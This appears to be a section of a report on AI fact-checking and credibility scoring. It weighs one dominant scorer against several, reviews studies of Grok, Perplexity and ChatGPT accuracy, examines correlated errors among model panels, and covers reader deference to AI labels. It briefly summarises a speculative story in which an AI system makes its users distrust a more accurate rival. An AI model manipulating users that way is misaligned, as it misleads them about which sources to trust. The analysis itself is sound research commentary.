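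Mattox and Krosse, who work for the philanthropic organizations Stand Together and Stand Together Trust, make a modern version of the case in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*. They argue that people must discover truth through open debate because nobody can program it. Their main target is government control, such as China's requirement that AI systems conform to "socialist core values". They praise FIRE's free-speech rankings of universities, where the top score rose from 64% in 2020 to nearly 80% in 2026, and want similar rankings for AI models. Their argument is therefore much stronger against an official scorer than against a popular private one.

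Other critics doubt that any scorer can have the authority its supporters want. *The Fragmentation of Truth* (2026) objects that automated fact-checking treats disinformation as a technical problem, and so turns a struggle over knowledge into "a data-management task". *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation*, an article on the Australian security-policy site The Strategist, says that when someone calls Grok into a political argument on X, one side often posts its answer in triumph while the other accuses Grok of bias or censorship. The argument then moves from what is true to who may define truth. The article argues that platforms should stop marketing AI assistants as neutral arbiters. The pattern it describes is familiar, but it doesn't measure how often Grok's answers settle an argument.

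The media scholar John Wihbey points out that AI systems learn from past records, but democratic debate often brings out knowledge and preferences that nobody has recorded yet. Suppose a driver in the bus-fare city posts that the ticket machines keep failing, so the official count misses thousands of riders. An automated scorer would find the agency's annual report, which contradicts the driver, and perhaps no published evidence that supports the driver. Wihbey wants AI models to treat their judgments as incomplete. Here, a suitable verdict would be that the claim conflicts with the published count and that nobody has yet checked the machines.

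Press-freedom officials have also warned about concentration. In October 2025, four officials from the United Nations and three regional bodies adopted OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. It isn't specifically about credibility scores, but it warns that AI systems for recommending and selecting content act as hidden gatekeepers and so concentrate power over public debate. It asks governments to address market concentration and set up independent testing, partly to give people "epistemic counterpower", the ability to question and challenge dominant sources of information. Mattox and Krosse also fear central control but worry far more about regulators.

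### The pluralist case

Pluralists want several scorers with different criteria, models and evidence. *Fact Checking in the Age of AI*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that a balanced AI may be impossible on sensitive political topics. For example, the answer to "Who was the best U.S. president?" depends on the values of whoever answers. R Street opposes centralized control of AI and trusts competition instead. It expects users to notice if a model leans to one side, share screenshots and switch to another.

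Being able to compare verdicts may be as valuable as being able to choose a scorer. In the bus-fare example, the claim that ridership had doubled scored either 0.6 or 0.25, depending on how the scorer weighted its sources. A reader who saw only one of these scores would take it for a property of the claim, but with both scores the reader could ask why they differed and find that the result depended on three blogs.

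Another argument for pluralism comes from the philosophy of science, where Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to show how a group can agree too early. In one version, scientists choose between two methods that succeed 50% and 49.9% of the time. In each round, every scientist picks the method they currently think is better, tries it 1,000 times, and updates their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

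If every scientist sees every result, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole group to abandon the better method. Nobody then produces the new evidence that would reveal the mistake. If the scientists form a ring in which each hears from only two others, misleading results spread more slowly, so some scientists keep testing the better method and the group is more likely to settle on it in the end. Stubbornness can have the same benefit, but a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. Zollman concluded that groups need diversity that lasts long enough for them to test the alternatives and then ends.

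Something similar could happen with a dominant scorer. Suppose it gives an "unsupported" label to a claim that a factory is polluting a river. Editors decide the story isn't worth a reporter's time, so nobody samples the water and the label stays. If a second scorer rated the claim plausible, somebody would have a reason to test the water. This argument applies only where belief affects what evidence people collect. It doesn't apply to a claim about bus fares, because the bus company's fare table exists however the claim is scored.

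*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) found that Zollman's result holds only in a narrow range of hard problems. Reduced communication helped when there were few researchers, when they collected little data at a time, and when the better theory was only slightly better. On easier problems, it only slowed learning. This suggests that diversity among scorers would be most useful on difficult questions with weak evidence, and might only cause delay on simple matters of record.

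The best-known historical example is also weaker than it first appeared. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuited to detecting the relevant kind. According to the usual account, his study persuaded researchers to stop looking for a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers for three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that causes most of them. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analyzed the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and found that scientists had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation. They add that other historical examples may be hard to find. Zollman's mechanism works in simulations, but it is uncertain how often it has misled real communities.

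Pluralism also requires scorers that really differ, rather than several apps that share one model. In the March 2026 working draft *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn that reliance on similarly tuned models can narrow the range of ideas people express in public, even if each answer is helpful and harmless. One of their remedies is for governments to buy AI from a wider range of suppliers.

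### Two replies

Supporters of a common scorer can reply that one may be unavoidable. Forethought doubts that building misinformation trackers earlier makes bad lock-in more likely, because some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway. If the people most worried about lock-in refuse to compete, that advantage may go to someone less careful. In the model above, some scorer will start with three users, so careful builders may as well try to build that one.

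This is a good argument against doing nothing, but any builder can make it, even one with a mediocre scorer. It also doesn't justify making a scorer hard to leave or impossible to inspect. Mill's objection still applies, because a dominant scorer would decide questions for other people even if its builders were careful.

The other reply is that if people can choose among many scorers, each political camp may pick the one that flatters it. Gooen (2025) imagines this in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a short piece of speculative fiction set in 2028. Trump supporters, the far left and the political middle each use an AI system that suits their views. Another system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Evaluations show that it is the most accurate, but few people care, and a rival becomes skilled at making its own users distrust the accurate system. When the systems bet against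 one another, they come to agree on precise, near-term facts. On other subjects, the losing systems develop worldviews that are hard to test, and most people end up locked in to one system.

The story shows how lock-in could occur without a single dominant scorer, though it isn't evidence. It also challenges the R Street Institute's confidence in competition, because users who like a scorer's slant have no reason to switch. R Street expects that users may "silo" themselves with models that share their worldview, but doesn't think government can or should solve this. It also opposes laws that would force companies to reveal how their models work, arguing that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help people game the system. But users who want to switch to a more accurate scorer need a way to identify it, and a screenshot that exposes a biased answer doesn't show how often a scorer is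 wrong.

Renault and colleagues found that Republicans on X tend to ask Grok and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity. This shows that some sorting already happens, but not that either group chose its bot for flattery. Mill would probably not have been satisfied with choice alone. He thought there was always hope when people had to listen to both sides, and that errors hardened into prejudices when they listened to only one. Showing readers several verdicts side by side comes closer to his standard than letting them pick a favorite. Another approach is bridging, which counts a judgment only when people who usually disagree with each other endorse it.

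Society may face more than one of these dangers. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback loops between people and AI systems are already making ideas more uniform and may later fragment them. Scorers built on one model and tuned for different audiences could do both at once by repeating the same factual errors to everyone while giving each audience the political slant it prefers.

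### Questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about scorers and the people who use them. The exception is Mill's claim that people need to hear the case against even their true beliefs, which we can't settle by measuring how often a scorer is wrong.

| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Do different scorers make the same mistakes? | If they share most errors, adding scorers gives little protection. If they don't, disagreement between them can reveal errors that a single scorer would hide. |
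| How far do readers defer to a label? | Strong deference makes a good scorer more useful and a bad one more dangerous. Readers who check the reasons can correct some mistakes. |
| Do publishers become more honest, or do they game the score? | The case for a common scorer assumes that honesty is the easiest way to a good score. A single set of criteria also gives everyone the same target. |
| How easily can someone manipulate a scorer? | One successful deception of a dominant scorer reaches most readers, while several different scorers may not all fall for it. |
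| Who could capture a scorer? | A dominant scorer is a more valuable prize for governments, owners and customers. Several scorers offer more targets, but each has less influence. |
| Do the alternatives work in practice? | Pluralism needs scorers that differ, and readers who compare them. If readers only pick favorites, a common scorer open to audit may do better. |

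## How accurate AI judges are and whether they make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often AI judges are wrong and how often they make the same mistakes as each other. The researchers mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and often compared the models' judgments with human ratings that are open to dispute.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

The best field evidence comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, a paper that counts fact-checking requests on X and has been revised several times. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, summarize the September 2026 version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*. That version counts 1,555,275 requests to Grok and Perplexity, about 7% fewer than the February draft.

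The researchers also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3, a model from early 2025, gave the same verdict as a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the margin of error is around seven percentage points, so the data can't show whether Grok matches a fact-checker's verdict less often than another fact-checker does.

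Neither figure is an accuracy rate. For a rough one, suppose that every post is simply true or false, that each fact-checker is right with probability $r$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 = 0.593$$

and $r$ is about 0.72. The same reasoning puts Grok at about 0.68. A scorer that never made a mistake would still agree with these fact-checkers only 72% of the time. A finer rating scale or shared mistakes would change the numbers, but low agreement among professionals limits what any such comparison can reveal. It is also unsurprising, given what people ask about. Two careful people could grade even the post about bus fares differently.

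The two bots also often disagree with each other. In the February draft, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had rated, and on 13.6% one bot rated the post true and the other false. Wack and Warren found more agreement in early 2026. Perplexity's search model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This doesn't prove that the bots had converged, because Wack and Warren asked only about each post's central claim and excluded posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve.

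Readers usually can't tell from Grok's answer which bot to believe. Of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren collected, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

People respond to these verdicts even though a bot may be wrong about three posts in ten. The February draft describes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which fact-checks by LLMs changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

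### Claims that someone has already checked

AI judges do much better when a person has already published the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked, using PolitiFact's six-point scale. F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, fall when a model applies a label to the wrong claims or fails to apply it to the right ones. Without outside sources, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models designed to reason at length before answering did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited any pages.

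When the models were then given summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best one reached 0.90. But those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and the search system put the right summary among the top nine 98% of the time, so a model could score very well by picking out the matching summary and copying its verdict. GPT-4o's web search had a similar advantage, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. The experiment shows that models can recognize and use a relevant fact-check, which is valuable when an old rumor returns, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they judge new claims.

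In February 2026, Full Fact began putting a neutral question about each claim it was checking to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before it published its own article. The models made multiple errors. Some wrongly placed pictures and footage in Iran or Israel, or mistook AI-generated political banners and a fake council poster for real ones. Full Fact concluded that LLMs weren't a foolproof way to check claims, especially in breaking news. In June 2025, DFRLab analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the Israel-Iran war and found that Grok's checks were often inaccurate and contradicted one another.

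Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported more favorable results. NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are compatible with Full Fact's because NPR and NewsGuard used falsehoods that had already been identified.

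Automated scorers may only partly make up for the shortage of fact-checkers. They can spread existing fact-checks faster and further, but they seem least reliable on new claims that no human has checked, which is where the shortage matters most. If fact-checking organizations keep closing, scorers will also have fewer published checks to draw on.

### Judging outlets by their names

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three 2024 models the homepage text of 2,302 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were less consistent on the outlets NewsGuard considered reliable, and GPT-4o mini marked a third of those as unreliable.

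Borderline outlets were the hardest to classify. Of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as having medium credibility, GPT-4o mini classified 75% as unreliable and Llama 3.1 66%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable. This may be partly because a homepage shows little about how an outlet corrects its errors, which NewsGuard's human analysts look into.

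In 2025, Yang and Menczer asked models to rate outlets from their names alone. According to *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026), the ratings matched those of human experts only moderately well, and whether the models gave a rating at all depended on how popular the outlet was. Such a system could therefore give a new or small outlet no score, or one based on little information.

Liao and Cao tested newer models that read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked the models whether this was a credible news source. In one model, the odds of "yes" ranged from roughly 550 to 1 in favor for The New York Times to nearly 100 to 1 against for the National Enquirer. The model's ranking of the eight outlets closely followed Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, although it rated the Daily Mail much higher than Media Bias/Fact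 Check did.

The study also used well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same stories. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence, and a respected name could make a suspicious article pass as credible. The models were asked about the source, so a sensible person would also give the name a lot of weight. The more serious concern is that a scorer might weigh the name just as heavily when judging individual stories, and so miss the rare bad story at a good outlet. Larger models were more sensitive to the name than smaller ones, so better models may not fix this.

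Models also favor some types of source over others, even when they have never encountered the particular source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations. Most models preferred facts from a government agency or newspaper to the same facts from a private person or social media account. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

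Repetition could reverse these preferences. In the bus-fare example, a model might at first favor the transit agency's annual report but then favor three blogs that copied one another. With extra training, Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. A developer who looks for this weakness can therefore correct much of it.

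### Political skew

Loru and colleagues found that, among outlets NewsGuard rated reliable, all three of their models marked right-leaning ones as unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Because these outlets had all passed the same human review, a difference in overall quality between left and right can't easily explain the gap. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers matched outlets on NewsGuard's verdict and not on its numerical score. Conservative outlets may have passed by smaller margins, which would make them easier to misjudge. But if NewsGuard is too hard on conservative outlets, as some of them complain, those that pass should be unusually good, and the models' harshness is even less justified.

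DeVerna and colleagues found that the websites GPT-4o's search versions cited had high NewsGuard scores and leaned left, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. The measure of leaning reflects who shared a site's links on Twitter, not what the site published, so a site could count as left-leaning simply because Democrats shared it more.

*@Grok Is This True?* reports that on X, both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and ordinary people. Republican accounts may have posted more falsehoods, or the human and AI judges may share a bias. Their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. The two bots' ratings skew the same way even though rival companies make them and the people who ask them for checks lean in opposite political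 directions. If the skew is a mistake, readers won't avoid it by switching from one bot to the other.

### Disputed answers

Nearly all these tests use human ratings as ground truth. An AI scorer that copied NewsGuard's ratings exactly would get a perfect score on a test based on them, even if NewsGuard had rated some outlets wrongly.

Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several sets of news website ratings, and the title of their paper reports a "high level of correspondence" between them. When DeVerna and colleagues replaced NewsGuard's scores with a list from that work, they still found that GPT-4o mostly cited highly rated sites. So results like theirs probably don't depend on which list a researcher chooses.

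Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. Rating organizations read one another's work, look for similar signs of good practice, such as published corrections, and often hire people with similar training, so they may make the same mistakes. High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about borderline outlets, where it matters most. Suppose that 90 of 100 outlets are clearly good or clearly bad and 10 are borderline. Two raters who agree on every clear case and each flip a coin for every borderline one will agree on about 95 outlets. Agreement about outlets also doesn't carry over to single posts, on which the fact-checkers hired for the X study agreed only 59.3% of the time.

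Sometimes the answer key is wrong and the models are right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model missed. All 37 gave the same "wrong" answer to one of these, and 36 gave the same "wrong" answer to each of six others. The models had sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. If several AI scorers contradict a human rating in the same way, someone has to recheck the evidence, because neither the scorers' agreement nor the human rating settles which is right.

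### Why an accurate scorer can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a platform runs a scorer on one million posts, of which 5% are false, and the scorer correctly classifies 90% of the false posts and 90% of the true ones. It flags 45,000 of the 50,000 false posts. It also flags 10% of the 950,000 true posts, or 95,000. Only 32% of its 140,000 flags are correct.

The scorer hasn't become less accurate. True posts are so common that a small error rate among them produces more mistakes than there are false posts to find. The share of false posts, which statisticians call the base rate, makes an enormous difference:

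| False posts in one million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 95,000 | 32% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |

The 50% row roughly describes a bot that answers only when asked. Wack and Warren found that when users asked Grok about a post and it gave a true-or-false verdict, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. This is only an estimate of how many of those posts were true, since it relies on Grok's own verdicts, and errors in both directions would pull it toward 50%. But people do seem to ask mostly about doubtful posts, and at a given error rate, a larger share of a scorer's "false" verdicts will be correct on those posts than on everything people read. If X showed Grok's verdicts under every post instead of only when users asked, the share of its "false" verdicts that were correct would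 probably fall sharply, even with the same model.

For 90% of flags to be correct when 5% of posts are false, the scorer would have to be right about 99.5% of the true posts. An operator could get closer to 90% by flagging only the clearest cases. If the scorer flagged half of the false posts and 0.5% of the true ones, then out of a million posts it would flag 25,000 correctly and 4,750 wrongly, so 84% of its flags would be correct. But the other 25,000 false posts would go unflagged, and readers might take the missing flag as a sign that those posts were true.

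The argument that scoring makes speakers more honest depends on flags harming the speakers who receive them. False alarms also weaken this argument, because readers who learn that two flags in three are wrong will probably start to ignore flags.

### Five judges and one mistake

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three are right is

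$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.8^{\,j}\, 0.2^{\,5-j} = 0.942$$

so a majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. If all five copy one judgment, the vote is right only 80% of the time, however many judges take part. If they copy one judgment on half of all claims and judge independently on the rest, the result is the average of the two, 87.1%. The correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for perfect copies, is 0.5 in this last case.

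Different LLMs often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. On another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors.

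Company names are a poor guide to whether models make independent mistakes. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Someone assembling a panel of scorers could easily have counted these models as separate opinions.

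More accurate models also shared a larger proportion of their errors, even across companies and designs. But because they make fewer errors, they can still give the same wrong verdict on fewer claims. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 12% of claims and give the same wrong verdict on half of those, or 6% of all claims. Two stronger models might both be wrong on 4% and give the same wrong verdict on 80% of those, or 3.2% of all claims. Readers would see a shared wrong verdict about half as often with the stronger pair, but they would get less warning when both models were wrong, because the two would seldom disagree.

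Shared mistakes also affect audits that use one AI to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that an AI grader tends to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was often largest for models from the grader's own company.

### What a panel of models can catch

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is similar to what a fact-checking scorer does when it compares a claim with a source. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

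The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. To express the loss, Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $k$ correlated judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

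The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\phi$, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

The real panel did worse than the simple copying example suggests. If the nine judges had copied one another on 39% of the items and judged independently on the rest, their vote would have been right about 84% of the time. Models tend to have trouble with the same items or interpret them in the same unusual way, so several can make the same mistake without copying. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed.

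Choosing models from different families seems like an obvious improvement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, which judged the same true-or-false claims. They measured how often both accepted a false claim. If the models wrongly accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, that rate is

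$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one version of the test, which read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why diversity helped so little. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If each model instead accepts 15% of false claims and the correlation stays at 0.36, the share falls to 6.8%. A more accurate second judge can therefore be a better safeguard than one whose errors are less correlated with the first judge's, and adding a weak model only for variety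 may make the results worse.

Operators can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite statements, for example one that put 61 below 72 and one that put it above. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. An operator could do the same for the bus-fare post by asking separately whether ridership at least doubled and whether it less than doubled. But the method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. It therefore gives a minimum for shared error and can't show that a panel is safe.

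A panel can still be useful, and the company Objection AI already relies on one. Kohli compares the panel with the best single model, which is a demanding standard because nobody knows which model is best without an answer key. The average model on the panel was right 67.5% of the time, so using all nine instead of picking one at random would have raised expected accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

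Disagreement within the panel is more useful than its majority vote. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those (90.9%). On the other 681, the majority was right only 63% of the time. An operator could publish the unanimous verdicts and send the rest to human reviewers, who would then see most of the panel's mistakes, but not the 29 items on which all nine models gave the same wrong answer.

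Those reviewers would add some of the independence the models lack. By the same formula, Kohli found that human annotators were equivalent to 5.79 independent votes on this task, compared with 2.18 for the models. Different evidence would help too. All nine models could read the transit agency's annual report correctly and still reject the driver's post about broken ticket machines. A tenth model with the same report would do no better, but a reporter who tried the machines might find that the driver was right.

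## How far readers follow an AI label

A wrong verdict harms the public only if people or platforms act on it. When a scorer calls a true post false, the number of people it misleads is roughly

$$M = v \times d$$

where $v$ is the number who see the verdict and $d$ is the share who change their minds because of it. The first number can be tiny. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. If one viewer in ten changes their mind, a wrong reply of that kind misleads about four people. If X printed the same verdict under a post with 100,000 viewers, it would mislead 10,000. Estimating $d$ takes experiments, and the results depend heavily on what the label says and where it appears.

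### A ChatGPT verdict beside the headline

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) randomly divided 1,000 people into four groups. Everyone rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines, and their own willingness to share them, from 0 to 10. The control group saw no label. One group saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies news by political bias, and another saw the same labels with the bias reversed. The last group saw a verdict from ChatGPT: accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. The headlines also carried randomly chosen numbers of likes, shares and comments.

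All the labels raised the average accuracy rating above the control group's. The Ground News label raised it most, with ChatGPT close behind, so the paper's title overstates this result. The paper also describes its hypothesis about AI and institutions as "strongly" supported in one place and "partially" supported in another. The title is accurate about engagement, since likes, shares and comments had no significant effect.

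ChatGPT had the advantage of affecting accuracy ratings more consistently across political groups. Ground News labels worked well when a headline matched the reader's politics but poorly when it didn't, and they were less persuasive among conservatives. ChatGPT also raised willingness to share the most. But the two labels give different kinds of information. A bias label shows which way the coverage leans, not whether the story is true. If it still makes a headline seem more accurate, readers may be responding partly to the presence of an official-looking label.

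The paper's statistics imply that the kind of label people saw accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy ratings. Within the ChatGPT group, ChatGPT's verdict on a headline accounted for about a third of the variation. That figure probably overstates deference, because ChatGPT presumably called the less plausible headlines inaccurate, and readers would have doubted some of those anyway. A better test would show different people different verdicts on the same headline.

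Readers also followed ChatGPT more readily when its verdict suited them, and their ratings rose when it endorsed a headline from their own side. When the verdict was a vague "somewhat accurate", they were nearly twice as likely to share their own side's headlines as the other side's. Highly educated people and heavy users of social media were more skeptical of ChatGPT's verdicts. The experiment measured whether people followed the label, so it can't show whether the label left them better informed.

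### When the label is wrong or unsure

An older experiment did check the AI's labels against the truth. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. They split each set of participants into four groups. The control group saw only the headlines, the second also saw human fact-checks, the third also saw ChatGPT's checks, and the fourth could click to see ChatGPT's checks.

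The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, and it was poor at recognizing true news:

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief when readers saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.75 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.12 points |

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzed the data, put ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% when "unsure" counts as wrong. ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines, yet its checks didn't help readers tell true from false. This ability, called discernment, is measured as the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. It fell by 4.5 percentage points among readers who had to see the checks, a drop small enough to be chance. The two significant changes in the table account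 for about 3.5 of those points. Those two changes are based on only six headlines, so their sizes may differ for other news.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines rather than reducing belief in false ones. Participants seem to have needed more help recognizing true stories than rejecting false ones, but ChatGPT labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true. The comparison also favors the human checks because they were presumably right every time.

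The 12.75-point fall gives a rough idea of how often readers defer to a wrong verdict. It amounts to about one answer in eight changing, so most people kept their original view. But nothing suggests that readers could tell wrong verdicts from right ones, because none of the correct verdicts changed belief significantly.

Making the checks optional didn't solve the problem. About half the participants opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened only a few. People were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines when they had opened ChatGPT's check than when they hadn't, even though the check correctly labeled them false. People may click mostly on stories they already find believable, so this difference doesn't show that the checks misled them.

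Later experiments are more encouraging. In *@Grok Is This True?*, LLM fact-checks worked about as well as professional ones. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) told 3,978 people across three experiments that either humans or AI-assisted systems had produced the fact-checks. The checks still helped people tell true from false when they were told AI was involved. Together, the studies suggest that ChatGPT 3.5 failed because its checks were wrong or vague, and that readers don't dismiss a check just because an AI wrote it.

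More accurate models should therefore mislead fewer people per verdict, unless readers also trust them more. If a scorer's error rate halves but readers become twice as likely to follow it, it will mislead as many people as before.

Deference also makes readers less useful as a check on the scorer. *Beyond AI advice* favors collecting human and AI judgments independently before combining them, because people who have already seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistakes. If the correlation between readers' errors is only 0.1, 100 readers are equivalent to about nine independent votes, according to the formula Kohli applied to panels of models. A platform that wants its users' ratings to expose a scorer's errors should collect those ratings before it shows the label.

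### Effects of a warning on other posts

Plenty of evidence shows that accurate warnings reduce belief in false claims. In a study led by the marketing researcher Cameron Martel, with more than 14,000 American participants, fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines reduced belief in them by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25% (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%. *Trust the crowd* (2026), an experiment with about 100 participants, found that expert and crowd-written checks both reduced confidence in false claims, with no significant difference between them.

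Surveys like these may exaggerate what happens on a real feed, where people scroll quickly while distracted. Glauser also reports field tests of ads that reminded users to think about accuracy. Among people who had previously shared misinformation, the ads cut such sharing by 2.6% on Facebook and by up to 6.3% on Twitter. A reminder is weaker than a warning on a particular post, so these figures don't contradict Martel's. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, has said resharing of a post drops by 50% to 60% once a Community Note appears on it, though X runs the notes and the figure is its own.

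A warning can also affect posts that don't carry one. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. According to MIT News, their two online experiments showed 6,739 Americans true and false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. 1Cademy's summary of the first experiment, *The implied truth effect*, says the boost to unlabeled false headlines was almost a third as large as the warning's effect on labeled ones.

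If that ratio held everywhere, a scorer that labels few falsehoods could do more harm than good. Suppose a warning lowers belief in a labeled falsehood by nine points and raises belief in every unlabeled one by three. If the scorer labels fewer than a quarter of the falsehoods people see, total belief in falsehoods rises. The increase for unlabeled falsehoods is probably smaller when warnings are rare, because readers have less reason to notice that one is missing. Warnings also make unlabeled true stories more believable, which is a benefit.

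It can be reasonable for readers to infer something from a missing warning. The cautious scorer in the base-rate example flags half of false posts and 0.5% of true ones, when 5% of posts are false. If it checks everything, only 2.6% of the unflagged posts are false, so the lack of a flag is evidence that a post is true. If it checks one post in ten, the feed looks much the same to a reader, but 4.8% of the unflagged posts are false, so the lack of a flag is almost no evidence.

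Pennycook and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when true stories carried a "Verified" tag, since readers could then tell a checked story from an unchecked one. Only an automated scorer could verify most of what people read, which favors wide coverage. But it would also put the tag on the false posts it missed. The scorer that is right about 90% of both true and false posts would verify 860,000 posts in a million, including 5,000 false ones.

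Warnings may also make readers doubt accurate news. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In these experiments, fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people more skeptical of true information as well as false. An *Author Correction* (2024) disclosed funding from Meta, which makes independent replication more valuable.

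The skepticism could come partly from the design of such studies. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that it can arise when a study shows people more false items than true ones. Participants may reasonably learn to doubt whatever comes next. On a feed where 5% of posts are false, the same habit would lead them to disbelieve far more true posts than false ones.

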